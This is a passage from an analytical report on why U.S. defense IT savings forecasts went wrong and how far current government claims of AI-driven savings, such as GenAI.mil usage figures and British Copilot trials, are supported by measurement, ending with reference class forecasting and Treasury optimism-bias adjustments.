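An analyst could have seen much of this in advance. The department knew that the SPS product met less than half of its requirements, and the Air Force had not mapped its procedures. Since October 2009, before approving a modernization project costing over $1 million, a senior official has been required by law to judge whether the work is as streamlined as possible and managers have kept customization to a minimum. According to GAO, the law also covered projects over $100 million that were already under way. ECSS was far above that threshold but continued for three more years, so requiring a check does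 not guarantee a timely decision.

### Missing baselines and unprecedented scale

The lack of a baseline can raise a forecast indirectly, because the analyst can choose a convenient starting cost and nobody can later show that it was wrong. For CIM, the central staff's starting figure for development spending was nearly twice the services' own. Ketrick and colleagues list a baseline among the conditions for a successful ERP system. The Army met that condition for warehouses in GCSS-Army, using 40 months of earlier data from a representative sample of units.

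However, part of this association comes from how the verdicts were reached. LMP's first stage is in the weaker group partly because the Army could document so little of its savings, which was partly because it had no baseline. The table might look the same even if LMP had saved the full $750 million. A baseline also helps only if somebody uses it, as the unknown total for GCSS-Army shows.

Only ECSS clearly went far beyond precedent in scale. Reviewers counted 28 times as many connections to other systems in ECSS as in any other ERP system. Extreme scale inflates a forecast because the estimator has no similar project to learn from. Bliss wrote that estimators of ERP programs had to invent their own methods because the usual ones for weapons did not fit. The number of users is a poor guide to this risk. The Air Force planned ECSS for more than 250,000 users, and the Army planned GCSS-Army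 for 168,000. GCSS-Army had about twice as many planned users as Navy ERP, and the Army still finished it.

### Features the better programs shared

Counting saved staff time as dollars without a matching budget cut raises a forecast. The forecasts for GCSS-Army and Navy ERP include such savings as clearly as the one for the Defense Travel System, so the practice does not distinguish the better programs from the worse ones. These savings are likely to stay unconfirmed. About half of the $12 billion forecast for GCSS-Army is staff time, and nobody has tested that half. The better programs may look better partly because the weakest part of their forecasts is the hardest to disprove.

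One program in each group borrowed an assumption from companies. The travel office took a 70 percent figure from one company and used it unchanged. The figure also depended on cheaper contracts with travel agents, but the department canceled its request for bids on one such contract in May 2006 because, GAO reported, the request did not match the services the department needed. The Navy drew on ten companies, discounted their results and paid an outside institute to check the estimate.

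Even the Navy's figures may have been too optimistic. Ketrick and colleagues argue that the military services are organized for war and have little power to dismiss or reassign staff who resist change. A company can cut its payroll after installing a new system more easily than the Navy can.

Distant benefits are just as common among the better programs. The Navy forecast that roughly three quarters of its benefits would come after 2015, and the Army forecast that 91 percent of the benefits from LMP's second stage would come in fiscal 2018 or later. Distant forecasts are harder to challenge because the officials who approve them will usually have moved on before the benefits are due, and circumstances have more time to change. Nobody had to revisit the travel system's forecast as the benefits came due, because department rules required no new economic analysis after a program's last major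 approval. However, CIM's forecast promised all its savings within five years and was no better supported.

The sponsor made the estimate in all eight cases, so that cannot explain why some went better, though it may have inflated all the forecasts. Outside review also did not cleanly separate the cases that went better from the rest. The Navy had an outside review, the travel program had none, and the Army's cost office reviewed the forecast for LMP's first stage.

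| Feature, in order of how well it separates the groups | Clear "yes" among five weaker programs | Clear "yes" among three better programs | Visible on the day of the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old systems kept running | 4 | 0 | Only as warning signs |
| Software fitted to old ways of working | 3 | 0 | Largely |
| No baseline | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| Scale far beyond precedent | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Assumption from another organization | 1 | 1 | Yes |
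| Estimate made by the sponsor | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| Most benefits over five years away | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Staff time with no matching budget cut | 1 | 2 | Yes |

Software and the missing baseline have equal counts, but software ranks higher because it directly affects how much a system saves, while a missing baseline mostly affects whether anyone can prove the savings.

Deciding how to respond to a warning sign is harder than spotting it. In February 2011 Ketrick and colleagues recommended holding back any service-wide ERP system that still had few users until officials had reviewed the problem it was meant to solve and the organization that would use it. This advice applied to ECSS, which the department canceled 22 months later, but apparently also to GCSS-Army, which began operational testing in August 2011 and which the Army went on to complete.

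### Honest error or a sales pitch

One of two competing explanations for why such forecasts err in the same direction is the planning fallacy, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in the 1970s. People planning a project imagine its steps going as intended and neglect how similar projects turned out, even when they know that most ran late. The remedy is to start from the results of comparable past projects, called a reference class, and adjust from there.

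Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, put more weight on deliberate understatement. In a 2002 study of 258 transport projects, he and his colleagues found that about nine in ten had cost more than forecast and that forecasts had not improved in 70 years. They argued that honest forecasters ought to have learned something in that time, so many must have understated costs to win approval. Flyvbjerg later allowed for both explanations, with deliberate understatement more likely where political pressure is strong.

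Several defense cases look like honest error. Bliss thought the 2005 estimate for ECSS was probably too optimistic but possibly as good as anyone could have made then. The officials behind the CIM figure admitted it was a judgment. The Army gathered baseline data that could have exposed a false forecast for GCSS-Army, which its officials probably would not have done if they knew the forecast was false.

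Flyvbjerg's argument about learning is also weaker for savings than for costs. Planners can find out what a bridge cost, but nobody measured most defense savings, so honest forecasters had no results to learn from. GAO noted in its LMP audit that White House guidance recommends looking back at results partly to improve later estimates. The argument still applies to costs, where the department had plenty of evidence that its estimates were too low.

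Other evidence points to pressure to forecast large savings. According to GAO, the department's leaders set savings targets for their management reforms in July 1989, and the staff worked out the CIM figure that fall. The Air Force and the Navy objected early to the staff savings forecast for the travel system. Accepting their objection would have cut the system's forecast net saving by 43 percent, and the program office kept the original figure. Bliss wrote that supporters of ECSS could stress its "extraordinary potential downstream benefits" without making clear what the later stages would cost.

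Program managers had an incentive to keep quiet about problems. Ketrick and colleagues found that a manager who recommended pausing or canceling a program still had to meet its cost and schedule targets or lose the funding. Managers who spoke frankly were not necessarily rewarded.

None of the audits of these eight programs describes an official who gave one savings figure in private and a higher one to an approval board, which would be the best proof of deliberate misstatement. SPS comes closest, since the department knew the product fitted poorly and the summary used for approval left out most of the costs. The Air Force, by contrast, told its superiors that the ECSS estimate was high risk, and they approved it anyway.

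Optimism can explain how most of these figures arose, but incentives better explain why officials kept them after colleagues had objected. Showing forecasters the results of past projects helps only those who want accurate forecasts. When a program's funding depends on the estimate, someone other than the program's officials has to make it or bear the loss if it proves wrong.

### How far to trust the ranking

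The sample has only eight programs, and they are not independent, since LMP appears twice and SPS grew out of CIM. If a feature occurred at random in five of the eight, the chance that those would be exactly the five weaker programs is 1 in 56. With eight such features, the chance of at least one exact match is about 13 percent. None of the actual features matches exactly, so luck could account for some of the ranking.

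Auditors' choices also shaped the sample. The Defense Logistics Agency's ERP system, which had more than 22,000 users in 28 countries by 2010, is missing because GAO's surveys left it out. If it also had customized software and no baseline, those features would look less damaging. We know about the borrowed assumptions only because somebody examined how the Navy and the travel office had built their estimates, and other forecasts may contain borrowed assumptions that nobody found.

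Knowing a program's outcome affects how an analyst codes its features. In 2005 GAO called the Navy's pilot projects failures, but Bliss later credited them with helping Navy ERP succeed. An analyst coding Navy ERP in 2005 might well have placed it with the weaker programs. The count of 28 connections for ECSS also came from a later review, although the Air Force could have counted them at the start.

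Finally, savings that nobody measured may still be real. Army officials told Federal News Network that they had not done the best job of explaining LMP's financial benefits in its first decade, so poor records may hide a better result. If LMP's first stage did save what the Army forecast, it belongs with the better programs. Two of the three leading features, old systems kept running and no baseline, would then appear clearly in both groups. The third, customizing software to fit old ways of working, would still have no clear case among the better programs. It would also have none there if GCSS-Army's time savings never arrived and that program belonged with the weaker ones. Customization is therefore the most dependable warning sign of the three, even though it ranks second on the raw count.

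## What governments now claim AI saves, and what has been measured

Savings forecasts for the earlier defense systems were in dollars, so auditors could at least investigate whether the savings had appeared. The Pentagon's claims for generative AI, software that writes text and code on request, are harder to check. Officials cite the number of users and give examples of hours saved, but the department does not appear to have published a dollar forecast that GAO could audit. The British government has published a monetary figure and has also tested an AI tool on its own staff.

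### How many people use GenAI.mil

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil to its workforce in December 2025. The website gives service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI models. At first it offered only Google's Gemini, and it added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. Officials have reported fast growth in its use, but they have not always counted the same thing.

| Date in 2026 | Number reported | What officials said they were counting |
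|---|---|---|
| Early February | 1.1 million | Unique users to date |
| April 23 | More than 1.2 million | "Discrete users" |
| June 12 | 1.5 million | People using AI every day |
| June 23 | Over 1.6 million | People who have used the platform |
| September 22 | 1.7 million | People who have used the platform |
| September 22 | About 500,000 | People who use AI almost every day |
| Late September | Over 2 million | Users in one week |

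The February count, which a Pentagon official gave to DefenseScoop, and the June 23 count from the CDAO (2026), the department's AI office, were both running totals. Between those dates, Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day," according to the transcript of the Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026). His figure fits the running totals so closely that it was almost certainly one too. Three months later, his deputy, James Mazol, put the number of daily users at about half a million (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*).

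The latest figures also conflict. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported more users for one week than the total Mazol gave that same week for everyone who had ever used the platform. Mazol may have been repeating an old number, since Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, had reported nearly the same total in early July.

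Even the starting point is uncertain. Michael said the department had 80,000 AI users in December 2025. Mazol dated the same number to the start of the second Trump administration, in January 2025, and said they were using "homebrew" models that the department's laboratories had developed. If Mazol is right, the 80,000 were not using commercial tools, and the rise to 1.5 million took 17 months instead of six.

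The growth is still impressive, and far greater than the Defense Travel System ever achieved. But a person who tried GenAI.mil once in January counts as much in the running total as someone who drafts contracts with it all day. Only the half million frequent users are likely to save much time.

### A 200-hour report in five hours

Michael's best-known example is about the reports the department must send to Congress. He said an employee could load the source papers into the software and have it draft a report that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time, "and do it in five hours." He offered this as an illustration and cited no measurement. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026), published in Fortune, reports his remark along with GAO's count of about 1,400 required reports in 2020. The department did not answer Fortune's questions.

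Multiplying the two gives an idea of what the example could be worth.

| Assumption | Hours freed a year | Posts, at 2,080 paid hours each |
|---|---|---|
| Every report took 200 hours and now takes 5 | 273,000 | 131 |
| The same, but staff spend 40 hours checking each draft | 217,000 | 104 |
| The average report took 40 hours and now takes 5 | 49,000 | 24 |

The saving in the first row is close to an upper limit, because Michael probably chose a long report as his example. It comes to 11 minutes a year for each of 1.5 million users, worth about $14 million in total at $50 an hour. If GenAI.mil saves a lot, nearly all of the saving must come from other tasks.

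DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reports that the department also asked for close to $30 billion in fiscal year 2027 for AI supercomputers and the infrastructure to run them. Most of that computing power may serve weapons and intelligence work, so the whole sum should not be counted as a cost of office software. But calculating the net saving from GenAI.mil would require knowing GenAI.mil's share of the spending, which the department has not published.

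Jacob Glassman, another official in Michael's office, told a similar story in April. He said a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil for a report to Congress and, about a week later, told him it was their best in five years. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), Glassman says there won't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the efficiency gains, and compares measuring them to measuring what offices gained by replacing typewriters with computers.

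He has a point about the total, since nobody can add up the time saved on every email. But the department could easily time a sample of its reports to Congress, because it writes many every year. It could record the hours staff spent on each one, including checking, and compare them with the hours spent on the previous year's edition.

In May, the department's chief AI officer told a House subcommittee that the department's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, "reduce costs." *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) does not give an amount. Stanley put the number of agents at over 60,000, but three weeks earlier Glassman had put it at 100,000. Stanley may have counted only the agents in use, while Glassman may have counted every agent anyone had built.

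### A forecast borrowed from other jobs

Analysts at the Mack Institute, part of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, made an unofficial forecast for the US military by applying gains measured in experiments on civilian jobs to military jobs.

| Military work | Civilian job or task in the experiment | Gain applied |
|---|---|---|
| Basic office support | Call center work | 14.0% |
| Intermediate office work | Writing | 40.0% |
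| Technical roles | Programming | 55.8% |
| Field operations | Physicians' cases | 6.5% |
| Administration | Consulting | 25.1% |

They then multiplied each percentage by 2,080 hours a year and by the number of people in the category. For an office worker in the second row, this gives a saving of 832 hours a year. But the 40 percent came from a writing task, and office workers also attend meetings, answer the phone and look for documents. Someone who writes for ten hours a week would save four hours a week, or about 200 a year.

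The figure for field operations has even less support. In the experiment, physicians took longer per case when they used AI. The analysts acknowledged this in a footnote but assumed a gain anyway, because they expected errors to fall and users to become more practiced over time. They may be right, but the figure is an expectation, and they applied it to soldiers in the field, whose work has little in common with diagnosing patients. The travel program's 70 percent figure was also borrowed from a different setting, but it came from an actual result.

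### Efficiency savings that do not mention AI

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump set up in 2025 to cut federal spending, promoted AI as one of its tools. The Pentagon has published several totals for its savings from that campaign, and Breaking Defense's *Mining for DOGE* compared them.

| Who gave the figure in 2025 | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon press secretary | Over $10 billion | Not explained |
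| Air Force | $10.4 billion | "Savings and cost avoidance" in the Air Force alone |
| American Enterprise Institute, a think tank | About $11.1 billion | Cuts that the fiscal 2026 budget documents link to DOGE |
| Pentagon budget overview | $13.8 billion | Staff, advisory contracts, travel and other reforms |
| Pentagon budget overview | Nearly $30 billion | Money moved to other priorities, including from canceled weapons |

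These figures cannot all measure the same thing. The think tank's analysts found only about $2.3 billion of Air Force cuts in the budget, less than a quarter of what the service announced. Nearly half of the Air Force's figure, $4.8 billion, came from ending or shrinking a single advisory contract. Todd Harrison, one of the analysts, pointed out that the military may never spend the maximum value of such a contract, so canceling it can remove money that nobody was going to use, which is cost avoidance at best.

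The $13.8 billion is the easiest to examine because the overview breaks it down into $6.8 billion from the civilian workforce and related funds, $5.5 billion from advisory contracts and research centers, $1.1 billion from travel and $0.4 billion from other reforms. None of these categories is AI, so none of the savings are credited to it. The other reforms could include some AI savings, or the staff cuts could have relied on AI to take over the work, but officials did not say so, and AI's actual contribution is unknown.

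Elsewhere in the government, DOGE used AI to choose what to cut. Rogelberg describes court documents showing that its staff used ChatGPT to flag grants connected with diversity programs and canceled one museum's $350,000 grant for a new heating and cooling system. The $350,000 saving came from canceling the grant, and ChatGPT itself saved, at most, the hours that staff would have spent reading the applications.

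### Britain's £45 billion and its 26 minutes

In January 2025 the British government's *State of Digital Government Review* estimated that full use of digital technology could bring the public sector more than £45 billion a year in savings and productivity benefits, equal to 4 to 7 percent of its spending. Ministers have often quoted the figure when talking about AI, but it covers digital technology in general, including moving paper and telephone services online. It also combines budget savings with time savings that would not reduce budgets, and it does not commit any department to a cut.

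The best-known British evidence on time savings comes from a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Excel. The Government Digital Service gave it to about 20,000 civil servants in 12 organizations for the last three months of 2024. Users reported that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, or nearly two weeks a year, and 82 percent said they would not want to return to working without it.

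Even if accurate, a saving of 26 minutes a day falls far short of £45 billion. Over 220 working days, it comes to about 95 hours a year. If all of Britain's roughly six million public employees, including nurses, teachers and police officers, saved that much time and an hour were worth £25, the total would be about £14 billion. The rest would have to come from changes that a writing assistant does not make, such as reducing fraud or automating whole processes.

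For an individual user, though, the software can be worth buying even if the claim is inaccurate. At Microsoft's list price of $30 a month, a license costs $360 a year, or about seven hours of work valued at $50 an hour. A worker would have to save two minutes a day to cover that. But the benefit is time, so an office that keeps the same staff spends $360 more per person than before.

The Department for Business and Trade ran a trial of Copilot with 1,000 licenses over the same months and published an evaluation in August 2025. The department asked users to keep time diaries and watched people do set tasks with and without the software. The two methods agreed on some tasks. People with Copilot summarized reports faster and more accurately. They also wrote better emails, but were hardly any faster.

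Users reported in their diaries that they saved time on data analysis, but in the observed sessions people with Copilot analyzed spreadsheets more slowly and made more mistakes. They produced slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse and would take time to fix.

The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made its staff more productive. It said measuring productivity had not been a main aim and it had collected little data on it. The effect on productivity is therefore unknown. Both trials tested the Copilot of late 2024, which was much less capable than the AI models of 2026.

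### Why people misjudge the time they save

Someone who reports saving 26 minutes is comparing a day with AI to an imagined day without it. People remember the draft that appeared in seconds more easily than the 15 minutes they spent correcting it. They may also count time saved on tasks they would have skipped without AI.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, showed how large this error can be. In the first half of 2025 it recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects. They listed 246 tasks from their own work, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards believed it had done so by 20 percent. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI.

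The programmers knew their projects extremely well, so they had little to learn from the AI, and they had to check and correct what it wrote. Other experiments of the period found gains. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) summarizes several, including one in which customer support agents became 14 to 15 percent more productive on average and novices 34 percent. The largest trial of coding tools covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that they gained an average of 26 percent, and that juniors gained most while senior developers who knew their code gained little or nothing, which fits METR's result.

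These percentages apply to particular tasks. The effect on a whole job also depends on how much of the job the tasks make up:

Share of working time saved = share of time spent on the task × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)

| Share of time spent on the task | Task goes 1.5 times as fast | Twice as fast | 40 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 25% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 24.4% |
| 75% | 25.0% | 37.5% | 73.1% |

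In Michael's example, the time falls from 200 hours to five, a 40-fold speed-up. An employee who spends a twentieth of the year on reports to Congress would save less than 5 percent of the year at that speed. An employee who spends three quarters of the year writing code would save about five times as much from software that makes coding only 1.5 times as fast.

### What changed in 2026

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer AI tools and more programmers. METR (2026) estimates that programmers from the first study finished their tasks in 18 percent less time with AI, while new recruits took 4 percent less. The uncertainty ranges run from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning programmers, and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new recruits.

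METR considers these results unreliable, for reasons given in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). Many programmers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do any work without AI, and others withheld tasks they did not want to risk doing without it. The experiment therefore missed the people and tasks that AI helped most, which probably made the gain look too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who volunteered.

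Timing work had also become difficult. If a programmer supervises three AI agents on separate tasks for an hour, a record that counts the full hour toward each task shows three hours of work, although the programmer spent only one.

Two other METR studies produced larger but more doubtful estimates of the gain. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group. In the other study, METR (2026) had an AI model read 5,305 records of seven employees' sessions with a coding agent and estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer by hand. The estimated speed-ups ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, but the researcher believed the true effect on productivity was substantially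 lower.

METR's newest experiment, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compares two AI models because few programmers will now work without AI. METR gave researchers eight hours of their own working time to make a program run faster and randomly assigned each of them an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, or a newer one, Fable 5. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

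This pilot is the strongest evidence of a large recent gain, because people were randomly assigned a model and a computer could measure the result. But it tested only one task, and a computer can rarely score work such as a report to Congress. The measured gain excludes any improvement the older model had already brought over working by hand, so the full gain on this task could be well above 1.8.

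METR also spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models.

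According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to take part of the conclusion on trust, although METR is independent of Anthropic and could state its overall findings freely. In any case, a company racing its competitors is more likely to use faster R&D to do more research than to cut its budget.

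### More code and more checking

Many companies report output instead of time. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites Google's statement that AI now generates 75 percent of its new code, up from a little over a quarter in late 2024. At Stripe, a payments company, agents complete more than 1,300 code changes a week with no human-written code. These numbers show how much people use AI, but they are weak evidence of savings, because nobody knows how much of that code the companies would otherwise have paid someone to write.

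Output counts are also easy to inflate. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of code changes each engineer completed per month. An engineer could double that number by splitting each change in two, without doing any more work.

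The extra code also needs checking. *Vibe Coding* cites records from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. In these records, individual developers kept their gains from AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster than those gains. The records are observational, so the teams might have had some of these problems without AI.

Developers can still save time overall when reviewing time grows faster than coding speed, because reviewing takes fewer hours to begin with. Suppose a developer writes code for 20 hours a week and reviews colleagues' code for four. If AI makes the writing 25 percent faster, it saves four hours. The developer still saves two hours overall if reviewing time rises by half, and saves nothing if it doubles.

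### From saved time to smaller payrolls

Few studies examine whether the time AI saves affects pay and employment. The most careful is *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard. It links a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces to official records of each worker's earnings and hours. The survey covered 11 occupations that AI chatbots could affect, such as accounting, customer support and software development.

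Users said that chatbots saved them about 3 percent of their working time on average, or about 14 minutes a day, half of what the British civil servants reported. But the records showed no effect on earnings or hours in any of the 11 occupations, and the data were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 1 percent.

The Danish data end in 2024, before companies began to use AI agents widely. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records to estimate that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to other workers since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations did not see such a decline. A change like this could lower a payroll, but it came mostly from companies hiring fewer beginners, and higher interest rates and earlier overhiring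 in the technology industry may explain part of it.

Some employers explicitly tie hiring to AI. According to *Vibe Coding*, the e-commerce company Shopify requires teams to show that AI cannot do a job before they ask for another employee. The company can record each post that goes unfilled as a result, and the manager has to get by without the extra person.

The Pentagon has worked in the opposite order, taking the money out of the budget first, as officials did with Corporate Information Management. Its fiscal 2026 budget removed more than 40,000 full-time civilian posts, over 5 percent of the total, mostly through resignations and layoffs that began before GenAI.mil opened. Glassman said that the department had lost "some really, really good people" and had supplied the software at the same time.

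If the department's half million frequent AI users each saved 26 minutes of an eight-hour day, as the British civil servants believed they did, the time would equal the work of about 27,000 people, or two thirds of the posts removed. At the Danish rate of 3 percent, it would equal the work of 15,000. But many of the users are soldiers and contractors, who did not hold those posts, and the time they save may not be in the offices that lost staff. To find out whether AI made up for the lost staff, the department would have to compare the work its offices completed before and after the cuts, and count the work they stopped doing or finished late.

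## How large a discount the record supports

Without such a comparison, anyone judging how much of an AI forecast to believe has to start from how accurate older forecasts were, and it is debatable whether defense ERP systems are a fair guide to AI.

### Whether the defense record applies to AI

There are good reasons to doubt that the record of older defense IT programs applies to AI. The Army took more than seven years to bring LMP to all its sites, while GenAI.mil had 1.1 million users about two months after it opened. An employee needs only an account and a browser to use a chat assistant, so the agency doesn't have to connect dozens of old systems or clean up decades of stock records first. The models also keep improving, so the British civil servants who reported saving 26 minutes a day in late 2024 might save more with a 2026 model.

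Forecasters have also tended to expect too little of AI. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 percent by September. AI also spread faster than most forecasters expected, assisting with 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025 rather than the predicted 4 percent. But the size of the error depends on the period. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skills.

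So defense officials promised more savings than their software delivered, while forecasters underestimated what AI could do. Both can be true because software that drafts a routine contract in ten minutes won't necessarily make the contracting office cost $1 million less next year. That also depends on how many people use the software, how long they spend checking its drafts, and whether anyone takes the $1 million out of the budget. Most forecasters expected AI to have had no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and according to Todd they were right. That could change quickly, and a single office could save money without any visible effect on GDP. But the accuracy of those economic forecasts means that forecasters can badly underestimate the technology without underestimating the savings.

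The defense record is most useful for the later steps, because turning freed hours into a smaller budget works the same way for AI as for an ERP system. About 18 people have to save 26 minutes each to free one eight-hour working day, so an office of ten cannot cut a post based on that saving. The Navy kept its travel clerks and gave them other work, and a manager whose staff write emails faster will probably do the same.

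The forecasters' incentives are also similar. Britain's Government Digital Service, which ran the Copilot trial, also estimated how much AI could save the civil service. The estimate appears in the government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026), which officials wrote to help departments "make the case for investment." To guard against optimism, they ask analysts to test pessimistic assumptions as well, but they give no advice on tracking the benefits afterwards, a step the Pentagon's program offices usually skipped.

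The record applies more fully to AI agents that update stock records or pay invoices. These agents must connect to the systems that hold the data, and bad records and outdated procedures can hinder them as they hindered ERP systems.

### How reference class forecasting works

Kahneman and Tversky's remedy for the planning fallacy has become a standard method, reference class forecasting, which has four steps:

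1. Choose a group of finished projects that resemble the new one and are numerous enough to show the range of results.
2. Divide each project's actual result by its forecast, and sort the ratios from lowest to highest.
3. Decide how large a risk of being wrong is acceptable, find the ratio at that point in the list, and multiply the new forecast by it.
4. Depart from the resulting figure only for differences that somebody can document.

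Suppose an agency expects a new system to cost $10 million, and ten similar projects had ratios of actual to estimated cost of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0. The median is 1.05, so an agency accepting an even chance of an overrun would budget $10.5 million. An agency accepting a one in ten chance would use the ninth ratio and budget $24 million. The average ratio is 1.7, which gives a budget of $17 million. Much of the gap between the average and the median comes from the one project that cost six times its estimate.

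Real IT projects follow a similar pattern. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 projects finished between 2002 and 2014, about half of them from US government agencies. Its data allow a comparison of forecast and actual cost for 4,677 of them.

| Projects | Number | Median cost ratio | Average cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,677 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
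| ERP systems | 1,612 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Private sector | 1,748 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Public sector | 2,759 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

The typical project finished on budget, but a small number went far over. In the most extreme case, a $1,500 job to customize workflow software ended up costing $425,000.

About 11 percent of the full 4,677 projects (495) more than doubled in cost. The 2022 article put 26.5 percent of observations in this tail, but Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2023) explained in *Author's clarification* that this was a share of the 1,870 projects that went over budget.

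These projects follow what statisticians call a power law, in which very large values are much more common than on a bell curve. Among projects whose cost more than doubled, the fitted curve gives

chance that the cost ratio exceeds x = (x ÷ 2)^–1.3

On this curve, about 41 percent of the projects in the tail cost more than four times their forecast, and 12 percent cost more than ten times. Their average is nearly nine times the forecast, which is enough to explain the overall average of 1.8 even if the other 89 percent of projects came in on budget. The researchers found more extreme overruns than the curve predicts.

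With such a long tail, the average also varies a lot between samples. *Why Your IT Project Might Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2013) found an average overrun of only 27 percent in 1,471 projects. One in six was an extreme case, and these overran by 200 percent on average, so the rest must have finished about 8 percent under budget on average.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that extreme overruns happen when a fault in one part of a system forces changes in the parts connected to it. They showed in a computer simulation that such chain reactions can produce this kind of distribution, but they did not trace the causes in the actual projects. If they are right, this risk is small for a stand-alone chat assistant and large for an agent connected to 30 databases.

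The data probably make IT projects look better than they are. Only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached agreed to take part, and firms that track their costs and are willing to share them may also manage projects better. The sample also excludes canceled projects like ECSS. The ERP projects had an average forecast cost of $3.9 million, while most of the defense programs cost more than $1 billion. The median defense program's cost estimate grew by about half. But the sample ends in 2014, before AI could write much of the code, so future software projects may have smaller overruns.

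### The British adjustments

*The Green Book (2026)*, the UK Treasury's rules for judging proposals, requires analysts to correct for optimism in proposals for significant public spending by raising the forecast costs and duration and lowering the forecast benefits. They should base the size of the adjustment on their own organization's past errors, or on those of similar organizations.

Analysts without such a record can use the general percentages in HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias* (April 2013), which are based on a 2002 study by the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald. The Treasury still applies this guidance in *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations*.

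| Type of project | What the analyst adjusts | Lowest adjustment | Highest adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and software development | Cost of building it | +10% | +200% |
| Equipment and software development | Time to build it | +10% | +54% |
| Outsourced services, including IT | Running cost | 0% | +41% |

The highest adjustment is the average error Mott MacDonald found in past projects, measured from an early version of the business case, not a worst case. Analysts start from it and reduce it as they show that they have dealt with the causes of overruns. Someone independent should check their evidence. With the Treasury's 200 percent adjustment, a $10 million software project starts at $30 million. If the team has dealt with half the causes, the adjustment falls to 100 percent and the estimate to $20 million. The 200 percent is much higher than the average overrun of 80 percent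 in the larger sample, partly because Flyvbjerg and colleagues measured from the final business case, when planners know more.

No category fits an AI subscription well. Outsourced IT services are probably the closest, so an analyst might add as much as 41 percent to the yearly bill. An agency that builds its own agents is developing software and should start from an increase of 200 percent.

### Why there is no such table for savings

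There is far less evidence on benefits. Mott MacDonald had too little data to recommend a percentage for benefit shortfalls, so HM Treasury tells analysts to work out how far benefits could fall before the project stops being worthwhile, and then to ask how likely that is. The 2026 rules call this point a switching value. They require analysts to lower the benefits but give no general figure for how much.

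Flyvbjerg and colleagues asked companies for forecast and actual benefits as well as costs, but their analysis covers only costs and, for some projects, time and effort. They explain that researchers usually use surveys to judge how well a finished system meets its users' needs, and that the surveys' fixed scales cannot record extreme results.

Transport planners have better data. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* finds that forecasts of both costs and benefits are overoptimistic at every stage of a project. In *Peer review of optimism bias research report*, the reviewers note that they could not repeat the analysis because the data were confidential. A discount based on transport projects would also be a poor guide to savings in staff time, because planners can count the cars on a new road but nobody has an equivalent count of hours saved in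 an office.

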